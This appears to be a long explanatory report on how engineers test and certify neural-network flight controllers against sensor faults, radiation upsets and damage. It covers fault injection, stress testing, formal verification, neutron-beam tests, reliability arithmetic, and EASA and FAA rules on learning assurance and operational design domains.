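In the hazard assessment, engineers consider the effect of losing each function, whatever the cause. Losing one of three airspeed sources might be minor. Losing all three, or accepting a false airspeed, could lead to a stall in the turn, so they classify it as catastrophic and set a probability limit of one in a billion per flight hour. They do not yet know how likely the failure is. Manufacturers commonly organise this work around ARP4754B, an industry guideline for developing aircraft and their systems. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) adds advice on applying it, but the advice is not a regulatory requirement.

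A failure-effects analysis starts from the individual parts. If an air data unit's power supply fails, its data stop. If its processor hangs, the last airspeed may repeat. If a probe heater fails, ice can block the probe and produce a believable false value. The method works well for tracing single faults, but it covers only the faults engineers think of. The analysis for the A330's air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU) had not predicted repeated spikes in its data.

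A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from the catastrophic event down to its possible causes. If each of the three units fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance that all three fail independently in the same hour is one in a trillion. But if severe ice blocks all three probes once in 10 million hours, ice accounts for almost the whole risk, which is then 100 times the limit. If the backup loses the aircraft in no more than 1 in 200 such failures, the overall rate is at most one in 2 billion hours, which is within the limit. The calculation shows which figures matter most, but other evidence has to support those figures.

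About 600 simulated failures without a loss would support the 1 in 200 figure with 95 per cent confidence, if they represent real failures well. Engineers can easily vary the bank angle, weight and gusts in a simulator, but they learn nothing about effects it leaves out, such as the airflow around an iced probe.

The next tests use the real flight computers, running their actual software, while a simulator supplies the sensor signals and responds to the commands. Engineers cut off the air-data unit in mid-turn and measure how long the software takes to detect the loss. If the software waits for five missing messages, 40 milliseconds apart, the policy uses an old airspeed for 0.2 seconds, or 20 commands at 100 a second. A simulation that marks the data invalid immediately would not include this delay. But tests with the real computers run in real time, so engineers can complete far fewer of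 them than simulations.

A full ground rig, often called an iron bird, adds the actuators, hydraulics, generators and wiring in their real layout. Pulling the air-data unit's circuit breaker on this rig might reveal that the breaker also powers a probe heater. The rig has no airflow, so machines have to create the probe pressures and push against the control surfaces.

Flight tests add real air, vibration and structural bending. The crew would switch off one unit in a gentle turn at a safe height, repeat the test in steeper turns and compare the results with the simulation. They would not block all three probes near the ground. A flight programme can cover only a few failures and conditions, so much of its value is in checking the models that cover the rest. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts analysis as evidence that an aircraft can stay under control and land after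 certain failures, "where that method has been shown to be reliable."

### Where a fault enters, and when

In fault injection, engineers choose where the fault enters, how large it is, when it starts and how long it lasts. The entry point determines which parts of the system the test covers.

| Entry point | What engineers change | What the test covers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Air pressure | Air-data unit, voter and policy |
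| Data link | Delay, delete or alter messages | Validity checks, voter and policy |
| After the voter | The selected airspeed | Policy only |
| Computer memory | Bits of the stored airspeed | Memory protection and policy |

Injecting a fault after the voter is useful for studying the policy, but it can make the whole system look worse than it is, because the voter might have rejected the false value. Injecting the fault at the probe is more realistic but harder to control.

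The most informative error sizes are often close to a threshold. If the voter rejects errors above 5 metres per second, an error of 4.9 may do more harm than one of 50, which the voter catches. Engineers therefore vary the size in steps. *Experimental Flight Testing of a Fault-Tolerant Adaptive Autopilot for Fixed-Wing Aircraft* (2022) describes simulations in which researchers weakened an autopilot's attitude controller by several amounts and compared flights with and without an adaptive correction. The same approach works for a learned controller, although the adaptive correction in these simulations was not a neural network.

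A fault's start time matters both within a manoeuvre and within a single control cycle. Losing the airspeed reading while the aircraft rolls into a turn may be worse than losing it once the turn is steady. Within a control cycle, a message lost just before the voter reads it has a different effect from one lost just afterwards. Engineers should also test faults that last slightly less and slightly more than each timer in the software. If the computers reject a unit after one second of bad data, for example, engineers should try 0.9 and 1.1 seconds. They should also try a fault that stops and returns, because the A330's flaw appeared only when a second spike came 1.2 seconds after the first.

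Engineers also have to check that each injected fault reached its target. A flipped bit has no effect if the program overwrites it before reading it, so a run without a failure may have tested very little.

The number of test runs grows quickly when faults are combined. Twenty faults form 20 × 19/2 = 190 pairs. With 100 start times and 50 flight conditions, testing every pair takes 950,000 runs, even if both faults start together and each has only one size and duration. If the second fault has its own 100 start times, the total is 95 million.

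If each run takes one minute, 950,000 runs would take 1.8 years on one set of real flight computers. A thousand processors, each simulating flight in real time, could finish them in 16 hours. Engineers therefore explore the combinations in simulation and repeat only the most informative ones on real equipment.

### Searching for the likeliest failures

Most of those 950,000 runs will probably end safely. A directed search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones, so it spends more time near failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a method that trains a second agent by reinforcement learning to make the system fail. The agent chooses disturbances x₁, x₂ and so on, and looks for a sequence that ends in failure while making

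log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + …

as large as possible, where p is the probability of each disturbance. Without this term, the agent might simply produce an impossible gust.

If the disturbances are independent and normally distributed, a disturbance of k standard deviations adds −k²/2 to the sum, apart from a constant. One gust of 4 standard deviations adds −8, while two gusts of 2 standard deviations add −4 in total. The two smaller gusts are about 55 times as probable, so if either sequence can stall the aircraft, the agent prefers the one with two gusts, and engineers would want to know about it first.

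In the 2018 study, researchers applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. They found several kinds of near mid-air collision and reported them to the developers, and the results contributed to the system's certification case. They also searched for cases in which ACAS X and the existing system, TCAS, performed differently. This comparison made them more confident that ACAS X would significantly improve safety.

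Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, tested a trajectory predictor that was still in development. Their search for failures varied the waypoints and conditions along the route. It found more failures, and more probable ones, than the baseline methods did. Conventional tests, which check software against its written requirements, might have missed these failures.

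Neither system is a learned flight controller, so these results support the search method more than they support any claim about learned control. The bit-flip search in a driving simulator, described earlier, did target neural networks, but an aeroplane in flight cannot stop as a car can.

The number of failures that a search finds is also a poor guide to how often they would occur, because the search looks for them deliberately. Engineers can correct for this if they know how much more often each fault occurs in the simulations than in real flights. If an air-data unit fails in one simulated flight in ten but in only one real flight in a million, each resulting crash counts as one hundred-thousandth of a crash. This correction, called importance sampling, depends on an accurate estimate of the real fault rate.

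### What formal verification can prove

A search for failures can miss some, but formal verification can prove that a mathematical model of the controller has none. For example, if the airspeed reading may be wrong by up to 3 metres per second, verification software can calculate limits on the network's command that hold for every reading in that range. No number of test runs could check every one of those readings.

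The simplest method passes the range through the network one layer at a time. Take two ReLU neurons with the same input, x:

h₁ = max(0, x − 2)

h₂ = max(0, x − 3)

The command is u = h₁ − h₂. If x lies between 3.5 and 4.5, h₁ lies between 1.5 and 2.5, and h₂ between 0.5 and 1.5. A quick method that treats these ranges as independent gives a command between 0 and 2. The command is actually always 1, because h₁ and h₂ change by the same amount when x changes. If the safe limit is 1.5, the quick method fails to prove that the command stays within the limit, even though it does.

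An exact method covers two cases for each uncertain neuron, one where its output is zero and one where it is active. With n such neurons there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, though good software can rule out most of them. In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues used a tool called Reluplex to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. Newer tools can check much larger networks, but usually only for small ranges around particular inputs.

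Those proofs cover one command at a time. Proving that the aircraft stays safe over many commands is harder because each command changes the next set of readings. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) addresses this problem. Small overestimates in the calculated range of aircraft states accumulate. If each step makes the range 1 per cent too wide and these errors multiply, the range is about 21,000 times too wide after 1,000 steps, or ten seconds at 100 commands a second. The usual test problems for tools that attempt these proofs therefore have tens to a few hundred neurons and at most about a dozen variables for the aircraft's state.

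*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) covers controllers that work from inexact estimates of the state. Hamilton-Jacobi analysis calculates the worst outcome that bounded errors can cause. Engineers often solve it on a grid, where the number of state variables limits the method more than the size of the network does. With 100 grid points for each variable, three variables need a million points and six need a trillion.

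These tools can handle a policy with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and three outputs, which has about 5,000 weights. Giral and colleagues' transformer has about 160 times as many parameters, so proving how it behaves in flight would be far harder.

The proof is limited by its assumptions as well as by size. Suppose the failed air-data unit freezes at 80 metres per second while the aircraft slows by 1 metre per second every second. After three seconds the error exceeds the 3 metres per second allowed for in the proof, so the proof applies only if the voter or a residual test has already rejected the frozen reading. Engineers also have to show that the computer's rounded arithmetic matches the model closely enough.

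### Power, lightning and radio-field tests

Laboratories test separately how the equipment handles power loss and interference, usually before it goes on the aircraft. These tests are needed because a proof about the network's mathematics does not cover such problems in the computer.

To test power interruptions, technicians cut the supply for different lengths of time and check whether the computer continues, resets or issues a wrong command. They also lower the voltage slowly, because a computer may handle an abrupt cutoff better than a long sag. The computer must run a realistic workload during these tests. The flight computer in the earlier stored-energy example would survive a 100-millisecond interruption with its accelerator idle but not with it running.

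Technicians test for lightning damage by applying pulses directly to the pins of a connector, and for upset by inducing pulses in the cable bundles while the computer runs. One flash of lightning can contain several strokes, so they also apply a series of pulses. A computer that recovers from one pulse in half a second may still fail if the next pulse arrives while it is restarting.

To test equipment against radio fields, technicians put it in a shielded chamber and transmit at one frequency after another. Going from 100 megahertz to 18 gigahertz in steps of 1 per cent takes 522 steps. At two seconds each, that is 17 minutes for one antenna orientation and one operating mode. Testing two orientations in each of four modes (cruise, a turn, flight after a sensor loss, and a restart) takes about 2.3 hours.

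The choice of modes matters for a neural network because many of its neurons may output zero with steady cruise inputs, hiding errors that would affect a turn. Technicians can compare every command with the one from an identical computer outside the chamber that receives the same inputs.

EASA has separate guidance on protection from lightning and from strong radio fields. Equipment that passes when tested alone can still interfere with nearby equipment once installed. EASA's *Acceptable Methods for Aircraft Electromagnetic Compatibility Demonstration* (2024) covers this problem. None of these tests reproduces a neutron striking a chip.

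### Neutron-beam tests

A neutron beam can expose a flight computer to many years' worth of atmospheric neutrons in a few minutes. *Single Event Effects Mitigation Techniques Report* (Mutuel, 2016) describes an experiment at Los Alamos in which a Honeywell flight control computer flew a simulated Boeing 737 through light gusts while neutrons struck it. At 34,000 feet and 45 degrees latitude, about 0.56 neutrons pass through each square centimetre every second. The beam was 262,000 times as intense, so a 25-minute run matched the neutron exposure of about 109,000 flight hours under those conditions.

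The computer had two processors that performed the same calculations and compared the results. When the results differed, the computer restored its data from an earlier cycle, which did not noticeably disturb the flight. With the recovery function off, it reset its commands instead. This did not noticeably disturb the flight either, but the manoeuvres were small, and a reset in a steep turn might have had more effect.

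However, the recovery system stopped in 41 of the 85 runs that Mutuel lists. In some runs the simulated aircraft went out of control, and normal operation resumed only after someone turned the computer off and on. Mutuel suggests that older software, which monitored repeated recovery attempts, probably disabled the recovery function in some cases.

The beam's intensity may have contributed to this. At 262,000 times the natural rate, one second in the beam equals 73 hours of flight, so errors that would normally be days apart can arrive during a single recovery. Engineers have to keep the beam weak enough for the protection to finish repairing one error before the next one arrives, or account for the difference.

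To convert a beam result into a rate in flight, engineers first calculate the chip's cross-section, σ, which measures how easily neutrons upset each bit:

σ = upsets/(neutrons per cm² × number of bits)

Suppose a 4-megabyte memory, with 32 million bits, has 16,000 upsets after 10 billion neutrons per square centimetre. Its cross-section is 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ square centimetres per bit, the value that Dyer (2018) uses for one generation of memory. At 34,000 feet, 0.56 neutrons a second is 2,016 an hour, so the rate in flight is

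5 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 2,016 × 32,000,000 = 0.0032 upsets an hour

This is one upset every 310 hours or so. The earlier estimate for the same amount of memory, based on conditions at 40,000 feet, was one every 42 hours. Altitude, latitude and the type of chip affect the result, and Dyer notes that some devices are about ten times as sensitive as this one.

Measured cross-sections also vary between laboratories. Mutuel reports that one type of chip had a cross-section of 2.56 × 10⁻¹⁴ at Los Alamos and 5.25 × 10⁻¹⁴ at another facility. Mutuel also gives an average of 10 to 100 upsets for each functional failure and recommends assuming 10 if no better data exist. At 10 upsets per failure, the unprotected memory would cause a failure about once in 3,100 hours.

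Testing each chip and adding up the error rates is easier than testing a complete computer, but it can miss errors that spread from one chip to another. Mutuel considers tests of complete equipment in a control loop the most accurate method. Such tests are rare, and manufacturers almost never publish the results, according to *Aviation Exposure to Solar Energetic Particle Events* (Hands, 2017). Oak Ridge National Laboratory also noted that few facilities are suitable, in a report for the FAA, which was then considering whether to make such tests mandatory for flight-critical avionics.

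### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

If a system fails at a constant rate λ, the probability that it flies for T hours without a failure is

e^(−λT)

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that a system's failure rate is no higher than λ, engineers need to run it without failure for a time T long enough that a worse system would have at most a 5 per cent chance of doing the same. Setting e^(−λT) to 0.05 gives T ≈ 3/λ. For a rate of one failure per billion hours, T is about 3 billion hours, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night about 342 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and if the network were retrained, the earlier hours might no longer count.

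A thousand processors, each simulating flight 1,000 times faster than real time, could complete 3 billion hours in about four months. But the resulting failure rate would be that of the simulated aircraft. If the simulator leaves out a cause of failure that occurs once in a million hours, more simulated hours will never reveal it.

Engineers can calculate the very small failure probability of a redundant system from the larger failure probabilities of its individual units, which they can test. Showing that an air-data unit fails no more than once in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours of testing without a failure, which 100 units can complete in under two weeks. If three units fail independently at that rate, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a trillion hours.

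It is hard to show that the three units fail independently. To stay within the one-in-a-billion limit, no more than one unit failure in 100,000 may have a cause that also disables the other two. Confirming this by testing would take about 300,000 unit failures, none with a shared cause. At one failure every 10,000 hours, that would again require 3 billion hours of testing.

Evidence that the units fail independently therefore has to come from the design. Engineers check the power supplies, cooling, wiring, software and maintenance for anything the units share. EASA's method for assessing how well a design tolerates common-mode errors includes a systematic search for weak points. Such an analysis can show that three computers have separate power supplies, but it is much harder to show that three separately trained networks do not share a gap in their training.

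Redundancy also depends on finding and repairing faults. If one unit works for the whole flight with probability R, and failures are independent, at least two of three work with probability

3R² − 2R³

Mutuel gives figures for a chip in the much stronger radiation of space. One copy has a 0.959 chance of lasting an hour, and three copies with a voter have a 0.995 chance. Over ten hours, the chance falls to 0.659 for one copy and 0.731 for three, because the first fault remains and after a second the voter can no longer pick the correct output. Repairing the copies every minute raises the ten-hour figure to 0.9991. Similarly, an air-data unit that fails silently in cruise leaves the aircraft with less protection when it begins its turn.

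### EASA's radiation memorandum

These calculations need a realistic upset rate. EASA's main guidance on this, memorandum CM-AS-004, issued in January 2018, advises manufacturers on the effects of atmospheric radiation on electronics but excludes solar storms. Aircraft certification previously had no specific requirements for such effects, according to ATSB's *Single event effect general risk to avionics*. Hands found no reference to upsets in the certification of the A330 and A340.

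The proposed text, which Dyer and colleagues quote, covers the radiation on a typical flight. EASA acknowledged that a solar event could raise radiation by a factor of 300 or more, but only for hours. It expected operators to learn of high solar activity from space-weather websites and route flights away from high latitudes, so it left solar events to operational limits.

This is reasonable for a long-term average because, as calculated earlier, even a storm like that of February 1956 adds less than 0.3 per cent to the average upset rate over 60 years. EASA also decided, in *Single Event Effects on Aircraft Systems caused by Atmospheric Radiation* (2021), that the general risk was not an unsafe condition requiring mandatory action. It asked operators to report suspected cases and acknowledged that later tests often find no fault.

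Dyer and colleagues argue that avionics standards should include space weather, and that manufacturers should test safety-critical systems in neutron beams. They think the best anyone can do for the foreseeable future is to measure a storm quickly once it has begun. This is a strong objection to relying on advance notice. In the 1956 storm, particle intensity rose in only 48 seconds, according to records Dyer cites. In November 2025, pilots received no radiation advisory.

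A storm also weakens the argument from redundancy, because a second computer is more likely to fail before the first has recovered. Hands warns that several simultaneous errors can defeat an aircraft's redundancy.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has suggested storm levels that manufacturers could use in tests. Hands reports that the IEC's 2017 guidance on extreme space weather puts a storm like that of 1956 at 1,000 times normal radiation, and a one-in-1,000-year event at 30,000 times. A laboratory could weaken its beam to 1,000 times the natural rate while the real computers fly a simulated turn. This would reproduce the peak of a 1956-like storm in real time and test whether each computer recovers before the next one fails.

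EASA does not appear to have revised the memorandum in response to the A320 event of October 2025. Its *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda*, dated 17 December 2025, still listed Issue 1 as the final version. The list includes drafts, but it has no second issue of this memorandum. In May 2026, Daniels also cited Issue 1 as the agency's guidance.

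## What regulators require of a learned flight controller

Tests show how a flight computer responds to the failures engineers thought to try. Regulators also want evidence that the developers found their mistakes. For conventional software, much of that evidence comes from how they wrote and checked the code.

### Tracing code to requirements

Under the main standard for airborne software, DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. If the controller must ignore any airspeed marked invalid, for example, an engineer can show a reviewer the lines that do this. Tracing also reveals code with no requirement behind it, which developers must justify or delete.

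A network with 5,000 weights has no line of code that sets its response to a false airspeed. That response depends on many weights together, and changing one of them to improve it also changes the network's other responses. Reviewers can still trace the code that multiplies and adds the numbers, but that code is the same for a good network and a dangerous one.

Developers also measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. If no test supplies an invalid airspeed, the lines that handle it never run, and coverage stays below 100 per cent. A neural network puts correct and frozen readings through the same calculations, so a single test case can give 100 per cent coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. A developer could therefore reach full coverage without ever testing a frozen sensor.

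### Learning assurance

EASA's alternative is learning assurance, which is planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained network must meet its requirements, cope with disturbances and generalise to inputs that were not in its training data. According to EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, the usual development cycle and safety assessment still apply alongside this work.

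Much of the evidence regulators require concerns the data. Developers have to show that the training and test data represent the conditions of use, keep the two sets independent, and record how each version of the network was produced from the raw data. They then measure performance on the test data and calculate an upper bound on how much worse it could be in service.

One simple limit uses n independent test flights. With a confidence of 1 − δ,

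true failure rate ≤ observed failure rate + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

For 10,000 flights and 95 per cent confidence, the added term is 1.2 percentage points. The limit holds only if flights in service resemble the test flights.

An average success rate can also hide a rare failure. If 20 of the 10,000 flights include a frozen airspeed sensor, a policy could crash in all 20 and still succeed in 99.8 per cent of flights overall. Developers therefore need separate results for each type of failure. Even if the policy succeeded in all 20 flights, they could only conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that its crash rate with a frozen sensor is below about 14 per cent.

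EASA's robustness objectives cover small input changes, noise, and behaviour in adverse or abnormal situations, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants whether their evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions". For a flight controller, abnormal conditions include sensor and actuator faults.

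Moving the network to the aircraft can introduce further errors. If developers train with 32-bit weights and convert them to 8-bit integers for the flight computer, they must show that the conversion has not degraded the network's behaviour. If they later change the processor, they must reassess which evidence still holds.

Learning assurance does not cover bit flips caused by particles in a correctly trained network. Engineers still have to analyse the hardware for these faults, using guidance such as EASA's radiation memorandum.

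### EASA's proposals of 2025 and 2026

EASA published its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It wrote these general specifications for all of aviation in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They cover AI that assists people or works with them under supervision, but not reinforcement learning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

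A second proposal, planned for 2026, would connect these specifications to the existing rules for aircraft and other parts of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency was moving towards such domain-specific requirements. Until these requirements are in force, a manufacturer can apply under special conditions, which EASA writes for a particular project. EASA was already using its AI guidance for special conditions in 2023.

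An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so earlier accounts of when EASA must finish its rules are out of date. The Act affects aircraft mainly through an article that amends Europe's basic aviation law, so most of its requirements will reach manufacturers as aviation rules.

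On 3 June 2026, EASA released the proposed third issue of its non-binding AI guidance, the AI concept paper. EASA (2026) says the new issue adds coverage of reinforcement learning and of operations in which the human is remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August.

Both additions matter for flight control. Most of the learned policies tested on damaged aircraft were trained by reinforcement learning, which doesn't use labelled correct answers that a reviewer could check. The policy's own commands also affect which situations arise in training. The reviewer therefore has to examine the simulator, the range of simulated failures and the reward. For example, a reward that penalises altitude errors but not rapid control movements may produce a policy that flies accurately but wears out the actuators.

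The proposed third issue keeps EASA's levels of automation. The descriptions below follow the essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026). The flight-control examples are illustrations, not EASA's classifications.

| Level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision | Sorts recorded sensor data after a flight |
| 1A | Helps a person perceive something | Highlights a suspect airspeed reading |
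| 1B | Helps a person choose | Recommends a diversion airport |
| 2A | Acts towards a person's goal, and the person can override it | Moves the elevator to follow the pilot's target |
| 2B | Shares a goal with a person, and the person can override it | Divides the work of an emergency landing with the pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts; a remote person steps in when alerted | Flies a drone that calls its operator after a failure |
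| 3B | Decides and acts with no person involved | Flies a drone that handles every failure alone |

EASA's levels describe authority, not the harm a failure could cause, so a network that moves an airliner's elevator may be only level 2A and still need assurance level A.

An override also helps only if it works in time. On Qantas 72, the captain's sidestick would briefly have had no effect on pitch. In its conference paper, EASA accepts that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough and asks whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations.

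According to the essay, the concept paper proposes "delegated oversight" for flights that no person is watching, with an independent system replacing the human supervisor. This closely resembles run-time assurance and depends on the same assumptions.

### When a safety benefit can lower the assurance level

Certification normally gives a system no credit for the accidents it might prevent. According to the essay, EASA proposes letting one of its boards reduce an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and the level could not fall below a set minimum.

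A learned controller could prevent more losses than it causes and still exceed the limit for catastrophic failures. Suppose serious damage occurs once in 10 million flight hours, a conventional controller saves 40 per cent of the damaged aircraft, and a learned one saves 90 per cent. The learned controller then prevents one more loss than the conventional controller every 20 million hours. It would reduce total losses if it caused losses on healthy aircraft less often than that, but one loss in 20 million hours is 50 times the limit.

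But the benefit is hard to demonstrate. Engineers would need about 60 million hours without a loss to show the required rate by testing, and the 90 per cent figure would come mostly from simulated damage. EASA's exclusion of the most catastrophic failures is therefore reasonable, although it excludes the controllers that could save the most lives. A learned function whose failure would be hazardous might gain more. If it qualified, it could move from level B to level C, the highest level at which EASA initially accepts learned items.

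The concept paper also allows for "shadow operations", in which a system gathers experience in service before anyone relies on it. For a flight controller, this could mean recording the network's commands while a conventional controller flies the aircraft. This would reveal strange commands on real sensor data, but not whether the network could keep the aircraft stable, because the sensor readings would result from the conventional controller's commands.

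### The joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324

Regulators usually leave the detailed methods to industry standards. SAE International and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, have been working on a joint standard for machine learning since 2019. It will be called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe.

The first issue of the standard covers only networks trained by supervised learning whose weights stay fixed in service, at assurance level C or below, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by SAE International and EUROCAE. Developers must first assess the hazards, and they cannot use the standard if the result is level A or B. The standard also excludes information security and human factors.

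The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. A separate report on reinforcement learning, with a target date of 30 June 2027, will analyse the gaps in the standard, so it may not give developers a method they can use for approval. The committee plans to cover more techniques in a second issue.

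The table shows where this leaves four kinds of controller described earlier.

| Learned part | Example | First issue of ARP6983/ED-324 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, supervised, level C or D | A virtual gyro whose failure would be at most major | Covered once published |
| Frozen, supervised, level A or B | The same virtual gyro, if a wrong estimate could cause a crash | Not covered |
| Frozen, reinforcement learning | Dally and van Kampen's policy for the simulated Citation | Not covered |
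| Weights change in flight | Neural-Fly for Fault Tolerance | Not covered |

Some controllers do not fit into one row. Giral and colleagues' transformer was trained by supervised learning on recorded flights, but those flights were flown by a teacher policy trained by reinforcement learning. If the teacher handled a jammed rudder badly, the transformer learned to copy its bad commands. A developer who used this route to bring a controller within the standard would still need evidence that the teacher's commands were right.

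### The US position

The FAA has no equivalent set of proposed rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* works within the existing certification system and adds new methods only where the old ones clearly fail. The agency wants to start with functions whose failure would do little harm, and to gain experience on lower-risk operations such as drones, experimental aircraft and cargo flights.

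For each project, an applicant and the FAA agree on the required evidence in an issue paper. For its cruising-altitude network, Collins Aerospace described the network, the conditions of use, the training data and the test results, and the FAA approved a method of showing compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues regard the project as proof that a network can be certified through existing processes. However, they all work for manufacturers, one of them for Collins, and advising on cruising altitude is very different from commanding an elevator. The agreement does show that the FAA will consider a network without waiting for the joint standard.

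The FAA is also concerned that the draft standard focuses mainly on how developers build a network and too little on the finished product. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the trained network, including its expected error, the confidence in its output, and its sensitivity to changes in the input. Sensitivity is particularly useful for estimating the effect of a sensor fault. If each metre per second of airspeed changes the elevator command by 0.2 degrees, an airspeed error of 15 metres per second changes it by about 3 degrees.

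The objection is sound, because a careful process can still produce a network that responds dangerously to a particular fault. But a sensitivity measurement applies only near the conditions where engineers made it, so the FAA's approach also depends on covering failures well.

The FAA's June 2026 report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, does not create a way to obtain approval. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the two agencies agreed that month to hold regular leadership reviews of certification pathways and flight-deck automation. Without a common method, a manufacturer may have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same network.

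### Networks that change in service

Neither agency is ready to approve a safety-related network that keeps learning in flight. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale that its proposal does not permit online learning in certified operations. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, developers would retrain the network on the ground and release each new version through a controlled, documented change. Operators would monitor the network's performance in service for deterioration.

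Retraining on the ground can correct a weakness that appears across a fleet, but it cannot help an aircraft whose aileron has just jammed. Retraining can also introduce new faults, so engineers have to repeat the failure tests on each new version.

The distinction between a frozen network and a changing one is not always clear. A recurrent network has fixed weights, but its internal state changes in flight and can represent a failed motor. Neural-Fly for Fault Tolerance stores similar information in last-layer weights that change. Both update some numbers by a fixed rule and respond differently after the failure, but regulators would probably treat the first as frozen and the second as learning.

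There is still a good reason to treat a recurrent network differently from a controller whose weights adapt in flight. Developers can train and test the recurrent network with its state changing as it would in flight, and limit that state to a known range. Weights that adapt without limits can take the controller far from anything the developers tested. Developers could reduce this difference by limiting how far and how fast the weights move and testing the controller throughout that range, but the first issue of the joint standard would still exclude such a controller.

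### Does the operational design domain include failures?

The operational design domain is the declared range of conditions in which a learned component is meant to work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that EASA uses "operational domain" for the whole system and "operational design domain" for the learned part, which needs finer detail. Developers use the operational design domain to judge whether their data are complete, estimate how well the network generalises, and decide what should happen when an input is unlike the training data.

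Developers have to list failures as separate conditions in a domain, because speeds, altitudes and weather alone do not distinguish a correct airspeed reading from a frozen one. The table gives two possible domains for the same uncrewed aircraft.

| Condition | Without failures | With failures |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | 70 to 140 m/s | 70 to 140 m/s |
| Airspeed reading | Within 3 m/s of the true value | May also freeze or drift |
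| Aileron effectiveness, λ | 0.95 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 |
| Rudder | Moves normally | May jam anywhere from −15 to 15 degrees |

The case for including failures is that there is little reason to use a learned controller that hands over to a backup whenever something breaks. It would fly only the healthy aircraft, which conventional control laws already fly well. The backup may also handle the damage much worse, as the conventional controller did in Giral and colleagues' damaged-wing simulations.

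The evidence is the difficult part. If developers divide airspeed, altitude, bank angle and weight into ten ranges each, they get 10,000 combinations. Adding ten ranges each for airspeed error, aileron effectiveness and rudder position raises this to 10 million. A thousand processors could simulate 20 flights per combination in a little over two days if each flight took one second of computing.

The number of flights is therefore manageable, but showing that they resemble real failures is much harder. Some faults, such as the A330's data spikes, are so rare that developers have very few real examples to compare with a simulation. Developers can deliberately weaken a control surface in a flight test, but they cannot safely reproduce every way a wing might break. Under Werner and colleagues' framework, they also need the distribution of each condition as well as its range, and nobody knows,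 for example, how often a rudder jams at 12 degrees instead of 5.

Leaving failures out makes the claim much easier to support. Developers can collect real data for the healthy aircraft, formal verification has a smaller range to cover, and engineers can verify the backup by conventional methods. The system then needs a monitor to detect when the aircraft has left the domain. Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, write that certification guidance requires monitoring of the operating conditions, including a check that they match the training distribution.

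Such a check has to consider combinations of readings. Let a be the nose-down angle and b the rate at which the airspeed is rising, each measured in standard deviations from its training average. If their correlation in training was ρ, the distance of a new pair from the training data is

D = √((a² − 2ρab + b²)/(1 − ρ²))

With ρ = 0.95, a normal dive with a = 2 and b = 1.9 has a distance of 2. If the airspeed reading freezes, its rate of change becomes zero. If zero is also the training average, b is 0 and the distance rises to 6.4. A monitor with a limit of 4 would accept the normal dive and flag the frozen sensor. Like a residual test, it could still miss a slow drift or give a false alarm.

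Even with a good monitor, a developer cannot exclude failures completely, because the learned controller is still flying when a failure begins. If the monitor takes a second to detect a fault and the handover takes another half-second, a controller that runs 100 times a second issues 150 commands between the start of the fault and the end of the handover. Faults too small for the monitor to detect may last the whole flight.

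A workable domain would therefore include every fault below the detection threshold, for any length of time, and larger faults for as long as detection and handover take. In this example, that means airspeed errors of up to 3 metres per second throughout the flight, and larger ones for 1.5 seconds. Engineers can test this limited set thoroughly. Larger faults that last longer can stay outside the domain if the backup has been shown to handle them.

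The remaining case is damage that only the learned controller can handle. To get credit for saving those aircraft, a developer has to include that damage in the domain and support the claim mostly with simulation. If losing control would be catastrophic, the controller also needs assurance level A, and neither EASA nor the joint standard yet provides a way to obtain it.
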